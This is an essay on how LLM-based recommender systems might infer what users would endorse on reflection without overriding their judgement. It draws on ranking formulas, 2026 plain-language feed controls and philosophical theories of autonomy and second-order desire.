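# Second-order preferences and LLM recommenders: inferring what users would endorse on reflection without overriding their judgement

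## What is a recommender trying to learn about a person?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items from a large set to show a person (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022, *How Platform Recommenders Work*) and in what order. Examples of these items are the posts in a Facebook feed and the videos on YouTube's homepage. To choose for a particular person, a recommender needs an internal account of what that person wants, called a preference model. Large platforms build this model mostly from behaviour, such as clicks, likes and time spent watching.

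People often click on things they would not endorse on reflection. Philosophers and engineers have therefore proposed that recommenders learn what users would endorse instead. This seems feasible with large language models (LLMs), which can read what people write about themselves. But when an LLM has to guess what a user would endorse, its guess may reflect the model's standards for what is worth wanting rather than the user's.

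Ana, Boris and Carmen each watch an hour of celebrity gossip clips every night. They watch the same clips for the same number of seconds, so their watch logs are identical. Ana wishes she weren't drawn to the clips. Boris is glad of them because gossip helps him relax. Carmen has never thought about how she feels about them. What should a recommender show each of them tomorrow?

More gossip seems right for Boris. For Ana it looks like exploiting a weakness, but she may not want a feed with no gossip either, since a person can wish they weren't drawn to something without wanting a company to police it. Carmen's case is harder because she has no second-order preference for the recommender to respect or frustrate, so whether it should carry on, ask her, or leave the subject alone is not obvious.

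### How a feed comes together

Feeds used to consist mainly of posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, describes the change in a post reproduced on the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* page: TikTok recommended posts from strangers from the start, YouTube switched in 2016, X and Threads followed in 2023, and Instagram moved gradually from 2020. Recommending posts from accounts a user doesn't follow requires inferring what they want, so feeds now depend far more on the preference model.

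The philosopher Étienne Brown sets out the usual pipeline. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, follows Thorburn and colleagues in dividing it into four stages:

1. **Moderation.** The platform removes or flags items that break its rules.
2. **Candidate generation.** A fast filter cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest this user.
3. **Ranking.** A heavier model gives each candidate a score.
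4. **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the order by looking at the items together, for instance to break up a run of posts from one creator.

The score in the third stage does most of the work. Brown reproduces a simplified version of it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} = {} & 1\cdot\Pr(\text{like}) + 3\cdot\Pr(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot\Pr(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6\cdot\Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot\Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot\Pr(\text{clickbait})
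\end{aligned}
$$

Pr is an estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user stays on the item. The added terms predict what the user will do, and the subtracted terms, which are included because no real platform optimises for engagement alone, estimate what kind of item it is.

In an example with invented numbers, a gossip clip has a 0.2 chance of a like from Ana, 0.02 of a comment and 0.01 of a share, an expected dwell time of 0.8 minutes, and a 0.1 chance of being clickbait. Its value is 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.1 + 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.56. A woodworking clip has higher chances of a like (0.3), a comment (0.03) and a share (0.02), and no clickbait penalty, but its expected dwell time is only 0.3 minutes. Its value is 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.79. The gossip clip ranks higher only because Ana is expected to spend longer on it. Boris and Carmen have the same log as Ana, so if nothing else distinguishes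 them, they get the same numbers and the same feed.

Ana's wants enter this calculation only as forecasts of her behaviour. Brown explains that the ranking model mostly works out how similar users engaged with similar posts, and that past behaviour counts most in deciding which users are similar. The predictions about Ana therefore draw partly on the habits of people like Boris. The scores also serve an end that is not hers, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the output of the whole process as the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals".

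Current systems follow the same pattern. X says it computes the final score in its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the scoring depends entirely on the user's past interactions and is designed to increase likes and reduce blocks. The ranking model shares its architecture with Grok, xAI's language model, but apparently still learns only from what people do.

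Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, gives a longer list of predictions, including how long a user will look at a post, whether they will share it, and whether they will take a screenshot. Facebook also predicts what users will say they want. It estimates the chance that a user will click "Show more", a button for asking for similar posts, based partly on how often they have watched a video for 30 seconds or more in the past month.

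Platforms can also use surveys. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) explains that the company combines predictions based on behaviour with some based on survey feedback. In principle, a platform could extend this by adding a term for endorsement to the formula, say *w* · Pr(the user would endorse watching this). If *w* is 1 and the probability for Ana is 0.1 for gossip and 0.9 for woodworking, gossip scores 2.66 and woodworking 2.69, so woodworking now ranks first. If the probability for Boris is 0.9 for both, gossip still ranks first for him. The difficulty is estimating these probabilities, which the platform cannot do from watch logs alone because Ana's and Boris's are the same. For Carmen, it is unclear what the probability would measure.

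### Wants, and wants about wants

Three terms distinguish kinds of evidence about what a person wants. A *behavioural signal* is a trace of use, such as a click, a like or watch time. A *revealed preference* is one inferred from what a person chooses or does, and a *stated preference* is one the person expresses, whether or not anyone asks.

Wants also differ in what they are about. A *first-order desire* is a desire for a thing or an activity, such as watching a clip. A *second-order preference* is a preference about which desires to have or act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the distinction influential, using it to explain what makes a person's will their own. All three viewers have the same first-order desire for gossip, but Ana has a second-order preference against that desire, Boris has one in favour of it, and Carmen has none.

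People can express both first-order and second-order preferences through what they say or what they do, so a recommender can't tell the two apart by whether a preference was stated or inferred from behaviour. "More videos about road trips, please" states a first-order preference. "I wish I cared less about celebrities" states a second-order one. A person who puts a time limit on an app may reveal a second-order preference through behaviour, though perhaps they only want to save their battery.

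Behavioural signals are ambiguous well before second-order preferences come into it. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping for twelve seconds on another, and lists some of the things that might have happened:

- The user enjoys videos of the second kind and would like more.
- The video caught the eye, and the user has no preference between the two kinds.
- It caught the eye, but the user thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather have the first kind.
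- It caught the eye, but the user thinks both kinds a waste of time and wants something else altogether.
- The user did not watch it at all, because their spouse was talking to them.
- The user watched it in order to hate it.

The recommender receives the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown adds that dwell time barely counts as a decision, because someone whose eye lands on a flashy clip has hardly chosen to watch it. The term "revealed preference" fits dwell time poorly because it suggests that the person chose between options they had in view.

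Proposals for better recommenders often blur the distinction between a person's present second-order preferences and their *idealised preferences*, which are what they would want under improved conditions. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Considered preferences are therefore idealised. Ana's wish is not, because she has it now, tired and on her sofa. If she learned more and thought longer, she might decide that an hour of gossip is harmless and that her guilt about it came from her mother. Her present second-order preference would then conflict with her idealised one, and a recommender built to serve "what she really wants" would have to choose between them.

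*Reflective endorsement* is approval of one's own desire after considering it, and it falls between the two. The reflection can be actual or imagined, and the result may depend on how it goes. Carmen spends an hour a night on gossip and has not reflectively endorsed the habit, but she might not reject it if she thought about it.

### What a language model adds

An *LLM recommender* uses a language model to describe the user, score the items or run the whole process. These jobs can be separated, and each gives the model a different kind of influence over what the user sees.

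The first job is to write a profile. The preference model becomes a few sentences in ordinary language, drawn from the user's history, their own words, or both, rather than a long list of numbers that nobody can read. Lazar and colleagues want users to be able to inspect and correct this profile. That would help Ana, who could open hers, find "enjoys celebrity gossip in the evenings", and add that she would rather not. But a model that has only the log must write the same profile for all three viewers. Any phrase it adds about how they feel, such as "likes to unwind" or "may want to cut down", is a guess that looks much like an observation in a fluent paragraph.

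Scoring is a more limited job. The platform keeps its ordinary pipeline, and the language model classifies items and rates how well each one matches the user. Lazar and colleagues call this an *LM-assisted* recommender. The advantage is that the model can apply criteria that would be hard to infer from clicks. Given the instruction "film news is fine, but nothing about anyone's divorce", it can use a clip's transcript to tell film news from divorce coverage. It still has to interpret the instruction, for example by deciding whether it rules out a documentary about a famous custody case.

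In an *LM-agent* recommender, the language model controls when to search for new items, call other software and update the preference model. Lazar and colleagues imagine an agent that gathers research papers from repositories, mailing lists and niche forums into one digest, so that the user no longer has to visit X to find them. They list three components that such an agent needs besides a profile: a record of what the feed has recently contained, including how varied it was; a way to find candidates; and a reasoning engine that combines everything to rank the items. The record matters because someone like Ana might accept one gossip clip a night but object to the fortieth, and a score that treats each clip separately cannot express that.

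The agent's mistakes are also the most likely to go unnoticed. If a scoring model misjudges a clip, the clip remains among the candidates, and an engineer can look up its score. But if an agent concludes that Boris would be better off without gossip and stops searching for it, nothing in his feed shows that those clips are missing.

### Plain-language controls in 2026

Several large platforms now let people steer their feeds in their own words. In February 2026 Meta introduced "Dear Algo" on Threads, its text-based social network. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days (Meta, 2026). Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. A later feature, "Your Algo", makes the requests private and lets people choose whether they last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon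 News' *Social media's next evolution*.

Google announced its version on 20 August. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026) wrote that users of Discover, the feed in the Google app, would soon be able to open a menu in the feed and describe what they want to see. Her examples include kitchen renovation ideas, "eco-friendly only", and videos about weekend road trips without camping. The feed adjusts at once and saves the request.

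Facebook followed in October by adding a chatbot prompt to "Your Algorithm", where users can add or remove topics in a list of their interests. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook may also ask people who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says that language models interpret the typed requests and that the ranking system combines them with what Facebook already knows about the user's preferences (InternetUA, *Facebook дозволить власними словами налаштувати стрічку й Reels*, 2026).

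Ana can use any of these. On Facebook, she can open a list that the system built from her activity, presumably find celebrity gossip on it, and remove that topic. This gives her more control than she had with the old pipeline. But the examples in the announcements are requests for topics, and a request for a topic doesn't include the person's reason for making it. Someone who is merely bored with gossip would type the same words as Ana. The difference between them hardly matters for tomorrow's feed, but it starts to matter if both linger on a gossip clip next month, because the bored viewer may have become interested again while Ana may just have slipped.

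The time limits may also be wrong for Ana, whose wish is lasting. A three-day limit suits someone following a tennis tournament. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook also gives newly added interests extra weight only for a limited period. A control that expires would make Ana restate her wish repeatedly, while the log gains another hour of evidence against it every night.

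Carmen will probably never open the menu. Lazar and colleagues note that typically only a small minority of users adopt the controls available to them. Brown cautions that the evidence for low uptake comes from older controls, such as "See fewer posts like this", and may not apply to conversational ones. Even so, a person who has never thought about her viewing has no particular reason to look for a way to change it.

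### Finding the answer without supplying it

Typed requests leave so much unsaid that the obvious next step is for the language model to infer the rest. The recommender has to work out what the user would endorse on reflection while avoiding *substitution*, the failure in which it replaces the user's judgement of what is worth wanting with its own.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Suppose a language model has learned the common view that celebrity gossip is a waste of time, and cuts it from all three feeds. Ana is delighted and would count as a success on a satisfaction survey, but her wish played no part in the result. The model would have done the same if she had felt as Boris does. Boris loses something he values, and Carmen's feed now reflects an opinion she never formed.

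The opposite policy is to infer nothing and act only on explicit instructions. This avoids that kind of substitution, but leaves Ana with her hour of gossip until she finds the right menu and words to change it. The policy isn't neutral, because some ranking still has to fill the feed, and the default favours whatever held her attention last night. A recommender that infers more can help more people in Ana's position, but it also has more chances to be wrong about people in Boris's. How much it should infer depends partly on why Ana's wish should count for more than her nightly hour of watching, when both express something she wants.

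## What makes a desire a person's own?

Ana wants to watch gossip clips, and she also wants to stop wanting to watch them. Both desires are hers, and on most evenings she acts on the first. Anyone who thinks the second should count for more has to explain why.

Philosophers have worked on this question since the 1970s, mostly as a problem about personal autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains autonomy as a person's ability to make their own decisions and act on them. These philosophers had addiction and moral responsibility in mind, but a recommender that scores items by how likely the user would be to endorse watching them also needs a definition of endorsement. Philosophers offer several, and the choice between them can change what the user sees.

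### Three addicts

The modern debate starts with Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He observes that animals have desires and that some even seem to deliberate, but argues that only people can also want to have, or not to have, a particular desire.

A person has many first-order desires, including some they are unaware of. Frankfurt calls the one that actually moves the person to act their *will*. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so he can understand them, even though he has no wish to take the drug. He wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to become his will. When someone does want a particular desire to become their will, they have a *second-order volition*, and Frankfurt thinks that having these is essential to being a person.

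Three addicts illustrate the difference. All of them have the same irresistible craving.

- The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and fights it, always without success. He wants to take the drug and wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win.
- The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to revive it.
- The *wanton* has no view about which of his desires should move him. He may be very clever about getting hold of the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants to be someone who acts on that desire.

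Frankfurt argues that one desire counts for more than another because the person has identified with it. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain from the drug, which makes that desire "more truly his own", and withdraws from his desire to take it. He can then say without contradiction that the force making him take the drug isn't his, although the craving is in his head.

Ana resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict and Boris the willing one. Carmen is a wanton about gossip, though perhaps about nothing else, since Frankfurt allows that adults can act wantonly on some desires and not on others. Unlike the addicts, Ana could presumably stop, but the comparison still holds because Frankfurt's account is about how a person's desires relate to each other, and people can side against a desire they are able to resist.

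On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug freely even though he couldn't have refrained, because he would have wanted to take it anyway. By that comparison, a recommender that cut the gossip it showed Boris because his log looked compulsive would be treating him as if he were Ana.

The doctor's case matters for Ana because "I wish I weren't like this" could mean that she wants to lose her taste for gossip, or only that she doesn't want it to run her evenings. One clip a night might suit her if she only wants to keep the taste under control, but it may keep the taste alive if she wants to lose it. A preference model built on Frankfurt's account would have to estimate which desires she wants to act on, and her words are evidence of that but not proof. Frankfurt says there is as much room for conflict and self-deception in second-order desires as in first-order ones.

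### Why stop at the second order?

Suppose Ana also wishes she were less hard on herself about gossip. This is a third-order desire because it is about her disapproval of a desire. If higher-order desires outrank lower-order ones, the recommender should now favor her desire for gossip, though if she later formed a view about that wish, it could change the result.

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire and gives the person no reason to favour it. Someone could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones.

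Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means that the person refuses to go on asking. If the commitment does settle the matter, then the commitment makes the desire the person's own, and the hierarchy of desires is irrelevant.

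Frankfurt tried again in 1988 with an analogy, which *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check the sum forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop when the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, Ana can stop when thinking again turns up no conflict. A recommender could test whether her answer stays the same when she returns to it. The analogy is weaker as a defence of the answer's authority. Repeated addition is reassuring because there is a correct total, and Watson was asking whether there is anything equivalent for a wish like Ana's.

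By 1992 Frankfurt was instead proposing that identification requires *satisfaction*, which Peeters quotes him as defining by the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition", meaning the condition of the person's whole mind. Because satisfaction is an absence, no further desire has to approve it, so the regress never begins. But as *Freedom as Satisfaction*, a critique of the theory, points out, the wanton seems satisfied too. The critique argues that one also has to know how the person came to be satisfied. Frankfurt's partial answer was to require that the person's lack of restlessness come from an appreciation of their own state. Boris meets this requirement, but Carmen doesn't because she has never examined her own state.

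Frankfurt's later lectures make Carmen's case harder again. *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes identifying with the contents of one's own mind as "the default condition", so common and effortless that people rarely notice it. Most desires belong to a person unless the person disowns them. Carmen's taste for gossip, which was neither endorsed nor disowned on the 1971 account, already looks like hers on this one, so the recommender has no special reason to ask her about it.

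In the lectures, Frankfurt also counts acceptance "in weary resignation" as consent. If Ana gives up resisting her gossip habit after some years and decides that this is just what she's like, the habit becomes, on his view, an authentic expression of herself. How she got there doesn't matter, because Frankfurt is concerned with a person's present effort to manage themselves, not "the story of how we came to be" in that position. This is humane advice for someone trying to live with an inherited temper, but it is a bad target for a recommender, because a feed that wore Ana down would then count as aligned with her will.

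### Wanting and valuing

Watson's own proposal does not rely on a hierarchy of desires. He argues that the distinction that matters is between desiring something and valuing it, which means thinking it good or worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

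Each person therefore has a *motivational system*, which moves them to act, and a *valuational system*, which produces judgements about the best thing to do. The two overlap a good deal, and a person acts freely when their valuational system determines what they do. This also gives Watson a way to stop the regress. People can reject one of their values only from the standpoint of others they still hold, because stepping back from all of them at once would leave no point of view to judge from.

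Valuing and second-order wanting often go together, but not always. Suppose Dina reads three romance novels a month on a library app. She enjoys them, but she hides the covers on the train and wishes she would rather read the prize-winning novels her colleagues discuss. She wants that wish to determine what she reads. On Frankfurt's 1971 account, the app should recommend the prize-winners. Her wish comes from embarrassment, but that doesn't matter on his account, because he says in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought about what is at stake.

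Watson argues that guilt that comes only from upbringing is no more a value than hunger is, even if the person expresses it in words like "wicked". Someone with a puritan childhood may feel guilty about sexual pleasure and still judge it worth pursuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as part of a good and defensible life. If Dina, on a calm Sunday, says that the novels are well made and a pleasure after a day of spreadsheets, and would defend them to her colleagues, then she values them and the app should recommend romance.

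Watson argues that people deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they should act on. So "Which of these would be worth your evening?" gets closer to Dina's values than "Which of your interests would you like to lose?", which she could easily answer out of shame. The timing of the question matters too, because a strong desire can affect a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. If the app asks at midnight, when Dina is forty pages from the end of a book, finishing it might seem worth staying up for.

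Behaviour is still evidence of what a person values. If Dina claimed to value the prize-winners but never felt any inclination to open one, Watson would count that as evidence against her claim.

Carmen has no opinion about her taste for gossip, but she may have opinions about how to spend her evenings. Perhaps she thinks learning Spanish would be a good use of them and has never weighed that against the hour she spends on clips. So a recommender has something to find out about her on Watson's account, but not on Frankfurt's early one.

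It may also lead the recommender to infer a more developed set of values than the user has. Watson concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate conceptions of the good. A language model can write such a conception for anybody in seconds, and a fluent statement of Carmen's life plan would look the same whether or not she had one.

Another difficulty comes from people who love something without thinking it good. Boris might say that gossip is worthless and that he wouldn't give it up for anything. He acts against his own ranking of what is worthwhile without being in conflict with himself. Watson conceded in a 1987 essay, *Free Action and Free Will*, that people can wholeheartedly embrace something they don't judge best.

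### No weight, or a little

Frankfurt and Watson do agree that a desire a person has disowned carries no weight at all, rather than just less weight. This affects how a recommender weighs a user's desires when it ranks a feed.

Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the more fulfilling life, though he recognises that he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he is giving anything up. Frankfurt makes the same distinction in the lectures. A person who identifies with a desire gives it some position in their priorities, however low, while a person who *externalises* a desire gives it none.

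In the invented example of Ana's feed, predicted engagement added 3.56 points to the gossip clip's score and a clickbait penalty subtracted 1, leaving 2.56. Ana would tell a friend that she wishes she watched less gossip whether she resembles the first man or the second. If she resembles the first, the recommender halves the credit for engagement, and the clip scores 1.78 − 1 = 0.78. It ranks below the woodworking clip, at 1.79, but still appears when nothing else scores well. If she resembles the second, the recommender gives no credit for engagement, the clip scores −1, and she should practically never see it.

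Boris's case raises a related question about whether he wants his interest in gossip to last. Frankfurt separates wanting something from *caring* about it. People who idly flick a crumb off a table do what they want, but they wouldn't mind losing the urge. Someone who cares about something wants to keep wanting it, and tries to revive the desire when it fades. If Boris's interest in celebrities starts to fade, a recommender that has classed him as willing might try to revive it. It should do that only if he cares about gossip, and he may not, even if he's glad of it at the end of a long day.

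### The history of a wish

The accounts so far are based only on a person's present state of mind. Lecture notes from MIT give a reason to think this isn't enough. Suppose someone implants a second-order desire in you by hypnosis, and you then bring your first-order desires into line with it. On Frankfurt's account, your will is still free.

Gerald Dworkin's remedy, developed in the 1970s and in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), is to require *procedural independence*. A person's reflection on their desires counts only if nobody has subverted their ability to reflect, for instance through hypnosis, deception or manipulation. People needn't think in isolation, since some influences, such as a good education, improve that ability. The requirement also allows some strange causes of desires. The MIT notes mention someone who pays a hypnotist to remove a craving for cigarettes. That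 change also came from outside, but the person chose it while thinking clearly.

For Dina, this makes the origin of her shame relevant. Suppose a teacher found a romance novel in her bag when she was fourteen and read from it to the class in a silly voice. Ridicule gives no reasons, so it doesn't seem like an influence that improves anyone's thinking. But she has had twenty years to reconsider. The test is whether the ridicule still keeps her from thinking properly about romance novels. A preference model would have to estimate that from her account of how she came to feel ashamed and from whether she can take the case for romance seriously.

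John Christman lets the person judge how their own desire developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), his test is whether they would have resisted that development if they had been paying attention to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), the test is instead whether they would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected on how it came about. Someone who is alienated feels more than mild regret. They experience the desire as a constraint and want to repudiate it. The reflection must be free of distortion, and the reaction must persist when the person reflects on other occasions.

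Dina can apply the test to her shame as well as to her taste. The shame fails if she remembers the teacher and thinks "I can't believe I'm still carrying that around", and passes if she thinks he was a bully with sound views on fiction. Under Dworkin's requirement, a language model would assess the teacher's influence on her, whereas under Christman's it would predict how she would react to the memory. Christman's leaves more of the judging to Dina, but only if someone asks her. In practice, few people review the history of their reading habits, so most of the reactions a recommender used would be simulated.

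*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls accounts such as Frankfurt's, which concern how a person's attitudes fit together, *structural*, and accounts such as Dworkin's and Christman's *procedural*. An interview might reveal how Dina's current attitudes fit together, but their history is harder to recover, especially if years of recommendations helped form them.

### Plans and policies

Michael Bratman's structural account starts from the fact that people plan, which the other accounts don't emphasize. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he describes adults as agents who reflect on their motivation, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as persisting through projects that take time. On his view, a person's standpoint consists largely of their *self-governing policies*, which are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding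 what to do.

Dina may have such a policy, since for two years she has alternated between prize-winning books and romances. Ana might have a policy of no gossip until she has phoned her sister. These policies are higher-order because they are about desires, but Bratman instead bases their authority on their role in holding a person's life together over time. Dina's policy connects this month's choice with last month's, and she relies on it when she reserves books. De Mello Ribeiro (2022) notes in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* that such policies, unlike ordinary desires, are also subject to rational demands such as consistency. This is a reply to Watson's objection that higher-order desires are merely more desires competing with the rest.

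Policies can also settle choices that values leave open. Dina may think both kinds of novel are worth reading and have no view about which is better. The app can then use her policy to choose what comes next, since her values don't rank the two.

The model would need to estimate what the reader's policy is, when it applies and whether she still holds it. Her stated plans would be evidence, and so would what she does after breaking one. If she skips a prize-winner in August, she has probably lapsed if she returns to the rotation in September, and probably changed her mind if she never returns. The app's records for August look the same in both cases. The model also can't score each book separately, because what she should see depends on what she read last.

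### When the higher order is only shame

Dina's wish to prefer other books might not deserve much deference, whatever its structure. In a criticism of Frankfurt that Peeters reports, David Velleman suspects that when people identify with some of their motives, they are often imagining a flattering version of themselves. Peeters adds his own example of a student who envies a rival's grade but decides to side with his desire to congratulate the rival. That desire may be who he is, or he may just not want to look like a bad loser. Dina hides her book covers from strangers on the train, which suggests that her wish comes largely from concern about how she looks to other people.

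The MIT notes contain a milder version of this worry, from the philosopher Jeanette Kennett, that someone might want to want strawberries because wanting them would be socially useful. If Dina wants literary tastes so that she can join in at lunch, a good podcast about the prize list might serve her as well as the novels.

Velleman also thinks that disowning a desire can do damage. He cites a patient of Freud's who loved and hated his father and, on Velleman's reading, fell ill from trying to disown the hatred. Peeters gives Frankfurt's reply that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while identification doesn't. Ana can admit that she wants the clips while refusing to let the desire govern her.

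Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder go further and deny that any one part of the mind represents the rest. Their paper *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape from slavery even though his considered judgement is that doing so is wrong. But the sympathy that moves him is present throughout his character, and readers rightly give him credit. On their view, an action reflects a person more fully when its motives are better integrated with the rest of the personality. They were writing about praise and blame, but the idea also applies to whether a desire is a person's own. Dina's taste for romance may fit with her long letters to friends, her interest in other people's marriages and her sense of humour, while her shame fits only with the memory of one classroom.

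Other critics also doubt that any one part of a person is privileged. Whittingham, in a thesis at University College London, calls accounts that privilege one part hierarchical and proposes a "horizontal" alternative. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) argues that people can see that they differ from what they would like to be without treating their shortcomings as alien. Ana might sincerely say, "I'm a gossip. I wish I weren't, but that's me."

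On this view, behaviour regains some of its value as evidence for a preference model. The model would estimate how well a desire fits with other information about the person, so a long, varied record would help. Language models are good at finding such connections, but they can produce plausible ones that don't exist. Fit is also a problematic target, because habits become integrated by lasting. Ana's gossip hour has shaped her bedtime, her jokes and what she talks about with her sister, so the longer a feed keeps her watching, the more her whole self appears to favour watching.

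Natalie Stoljar objects on different grounds. In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), she discusses women who take risks with contraception partly because they have absorbed norms about how women should behave. These women may have thought carefully about the choice and pass every procedural test, yet many feminists judge that it isn't autonomous. Stoljar concludes that the content of the norm matters as well as how the person came to accept it. Hers is one of the more demanding *relational* theories, which make autonomy depend partly on a person's social relations. It could apply to Dina, since women write and read most romance novels, and some of the scorn for the genre is scorn for them. If her shame expresses that scorn, then on this theory the app should discount it even if she has considered it and agrees with it.

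*Autonomy and Orthonomy* makes a related argument that autonomy requires responsiveness to reasons, because standard theories allow a person to be autonomous while holding false beliefs and abject political commitments, which makes it hard to see why autonomy is worth having. The requirement is attractive because, without something like it, a prejudice someone has thoroughly absorbed has as much authority as a conviction they worked hard to reach.

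But a recommender that adopted this theory would need a list of oppressive norms or good reasons, and that list would come from the model or the company that trained it. If Dina says she wants to read other books, the system might attribute that wish to patriarchal norms. Even if it were right, it would be using a theory meant to protect her to replace her view of romance novels with its own.

### What each account asks a model to estimate

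Suppose everything said about Dina is true at once. She wants her wish for better taste to win, defends romance on calm Sundays, recoils from her shame when she remembers the teacher, and has kept to her rotation for two years.

| Account | What the model would estimate | Evidence that would bear on it | What Dina should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | Which desire she wants to act on | What she says about her own tastes; attempts to change them | Prize-winners |
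| Frankfurt, 2005 | Whether she has disowned the taste or accepts it, even wearily | Whether she still resists it | Romance if she has given up the fight, otherwise prize-winners |
| Watson | What she judges worth reading | Her reasons, given at a calm moment | Romance |
| Dworkin | Whether some influence has subverted her reflection | How the shame arose; whether she can consider the other side | Unclear, because twenty years have passed |
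| Christman | Whether the history of the taste or the shame would alienate her | Her reaction when she recalls that history | Romance |
| Bratman | Which standing policy she holds now | Plans, and what she does after a lapse | Whichever comes next in the rotation |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | How well each attitude fits the rest of her | A long record across many parts of her life | Romance |
| Stoljar | Whether her shame expresses an oppressive norm | The content of the norm and its social setting | Romance, if it does |

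The choice of definition can change the ranking. Suppose the ordinary pipeline scores a romance at 2.4 and a prize-winner at 2.0, and the platform adds the probability that Dina would endorse each one, with a weight of 1. A model trained on Frankfurt's early definition might put those probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9, which ranks the prize-winner first by 2.9 to 2.5. Under Watson's definition they might be 0.9 and 0.5, which ranks the romance first by 3.3 to 2.5. Neither model is wrong about Dina, since each applies a different definition. An engineer who writes "would the user endorse this?" in a prompt without defining "endorse" leaves the choice of definition to the language model.

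It may also be a mistake to look for one quantity. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister observes that different theories of autonomy use "endorsement" to mean having a second-order desire, treating a desire as a reason, or not being alienated from it. She argues that all of them have difficulty accounting for certain people, and that two distinct forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy. A system that estimated each form separately could at least detect when the estimates diverge, as they do for Dina, and ask her. Christine Korsgaard's test of reflective endorsement and theories about ideal advisers are attempts to work out how that conversation should go.

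### Authenticity in a feed

Brown is one of the few philosophers who have applied this material directly to recommenders. He argues that authenticity, or being true to oneself, has several dimensions, so a person can be more authentic in one way and less in another. He concentrates on two of these dimensions.

The idea of *volitional alignment* comes from Frankfurt. On this view, a person is authentic to the extent that they act on desires they wholeheartedly endorse. Brown's example is a woman who became a lawyer to please her parents but really wants to paint. Brown argues that current recommenders work against volitional alignment by design, because the behaviour they learn from is a poor guide to second-order desires.

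The other dimension is *self-understanding*. The lawyer can't follow her deeper desire until she knows what it is, and she may find out only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Brown holds that people learn who they are from others as much as from introspection, and he thinks a recommender can also teach people about what they want to want, even if it frustrates those desires. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic".

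Users can draw false conclusions about themselves from what a recommender shows them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her family to change that. But the system had chosen the posts mainly based on her London neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to include an explanation of what "users like you" means, and in particular whether it refers to what people do or where they live.

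Brown also considers an objection from the philosopher Casey Doyle, who argues that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel or want surrender the job of making up their own minds. He replies that House used Netflix's recommendations to raise a question only she could answer, rather than deferring to them. This reply works for House, but it works less well for a system that writes "you value calm, thoughtful content" at the top of a profile, because that sentence gives the user an answer and leaves them nothing to work out.

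As a definition of what to aim for, volitional alignment has most of the problems of Frankfurt's early account. Brown treats second-order desires as the ones people reflectively endorse, whereas Frankfurt had allowed them to be thoughtless. Dina's difficulty is that she wants to be rid of her taste but may not endorse that desire on reflection. Brown's second dimension partly helps, since she might stop wanting to be rid of her taste if she understood where her shame came from. He also suggests that second-order desires should derive from a vision of flourishing suited to the particular person, which would help if it were clear who should supply that vision.

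The two aims can conflict. Brown points out that if House had controlled her feed completely, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music and might not have learned what she did. He would keep controls but have them show users the groupings the recommender has made. For example, a user might be told that they often engage with posts popular in a certain community and asked whether they'd like more. In a footnote, he adds that a recommender might ask a user's friends, if the user consents.

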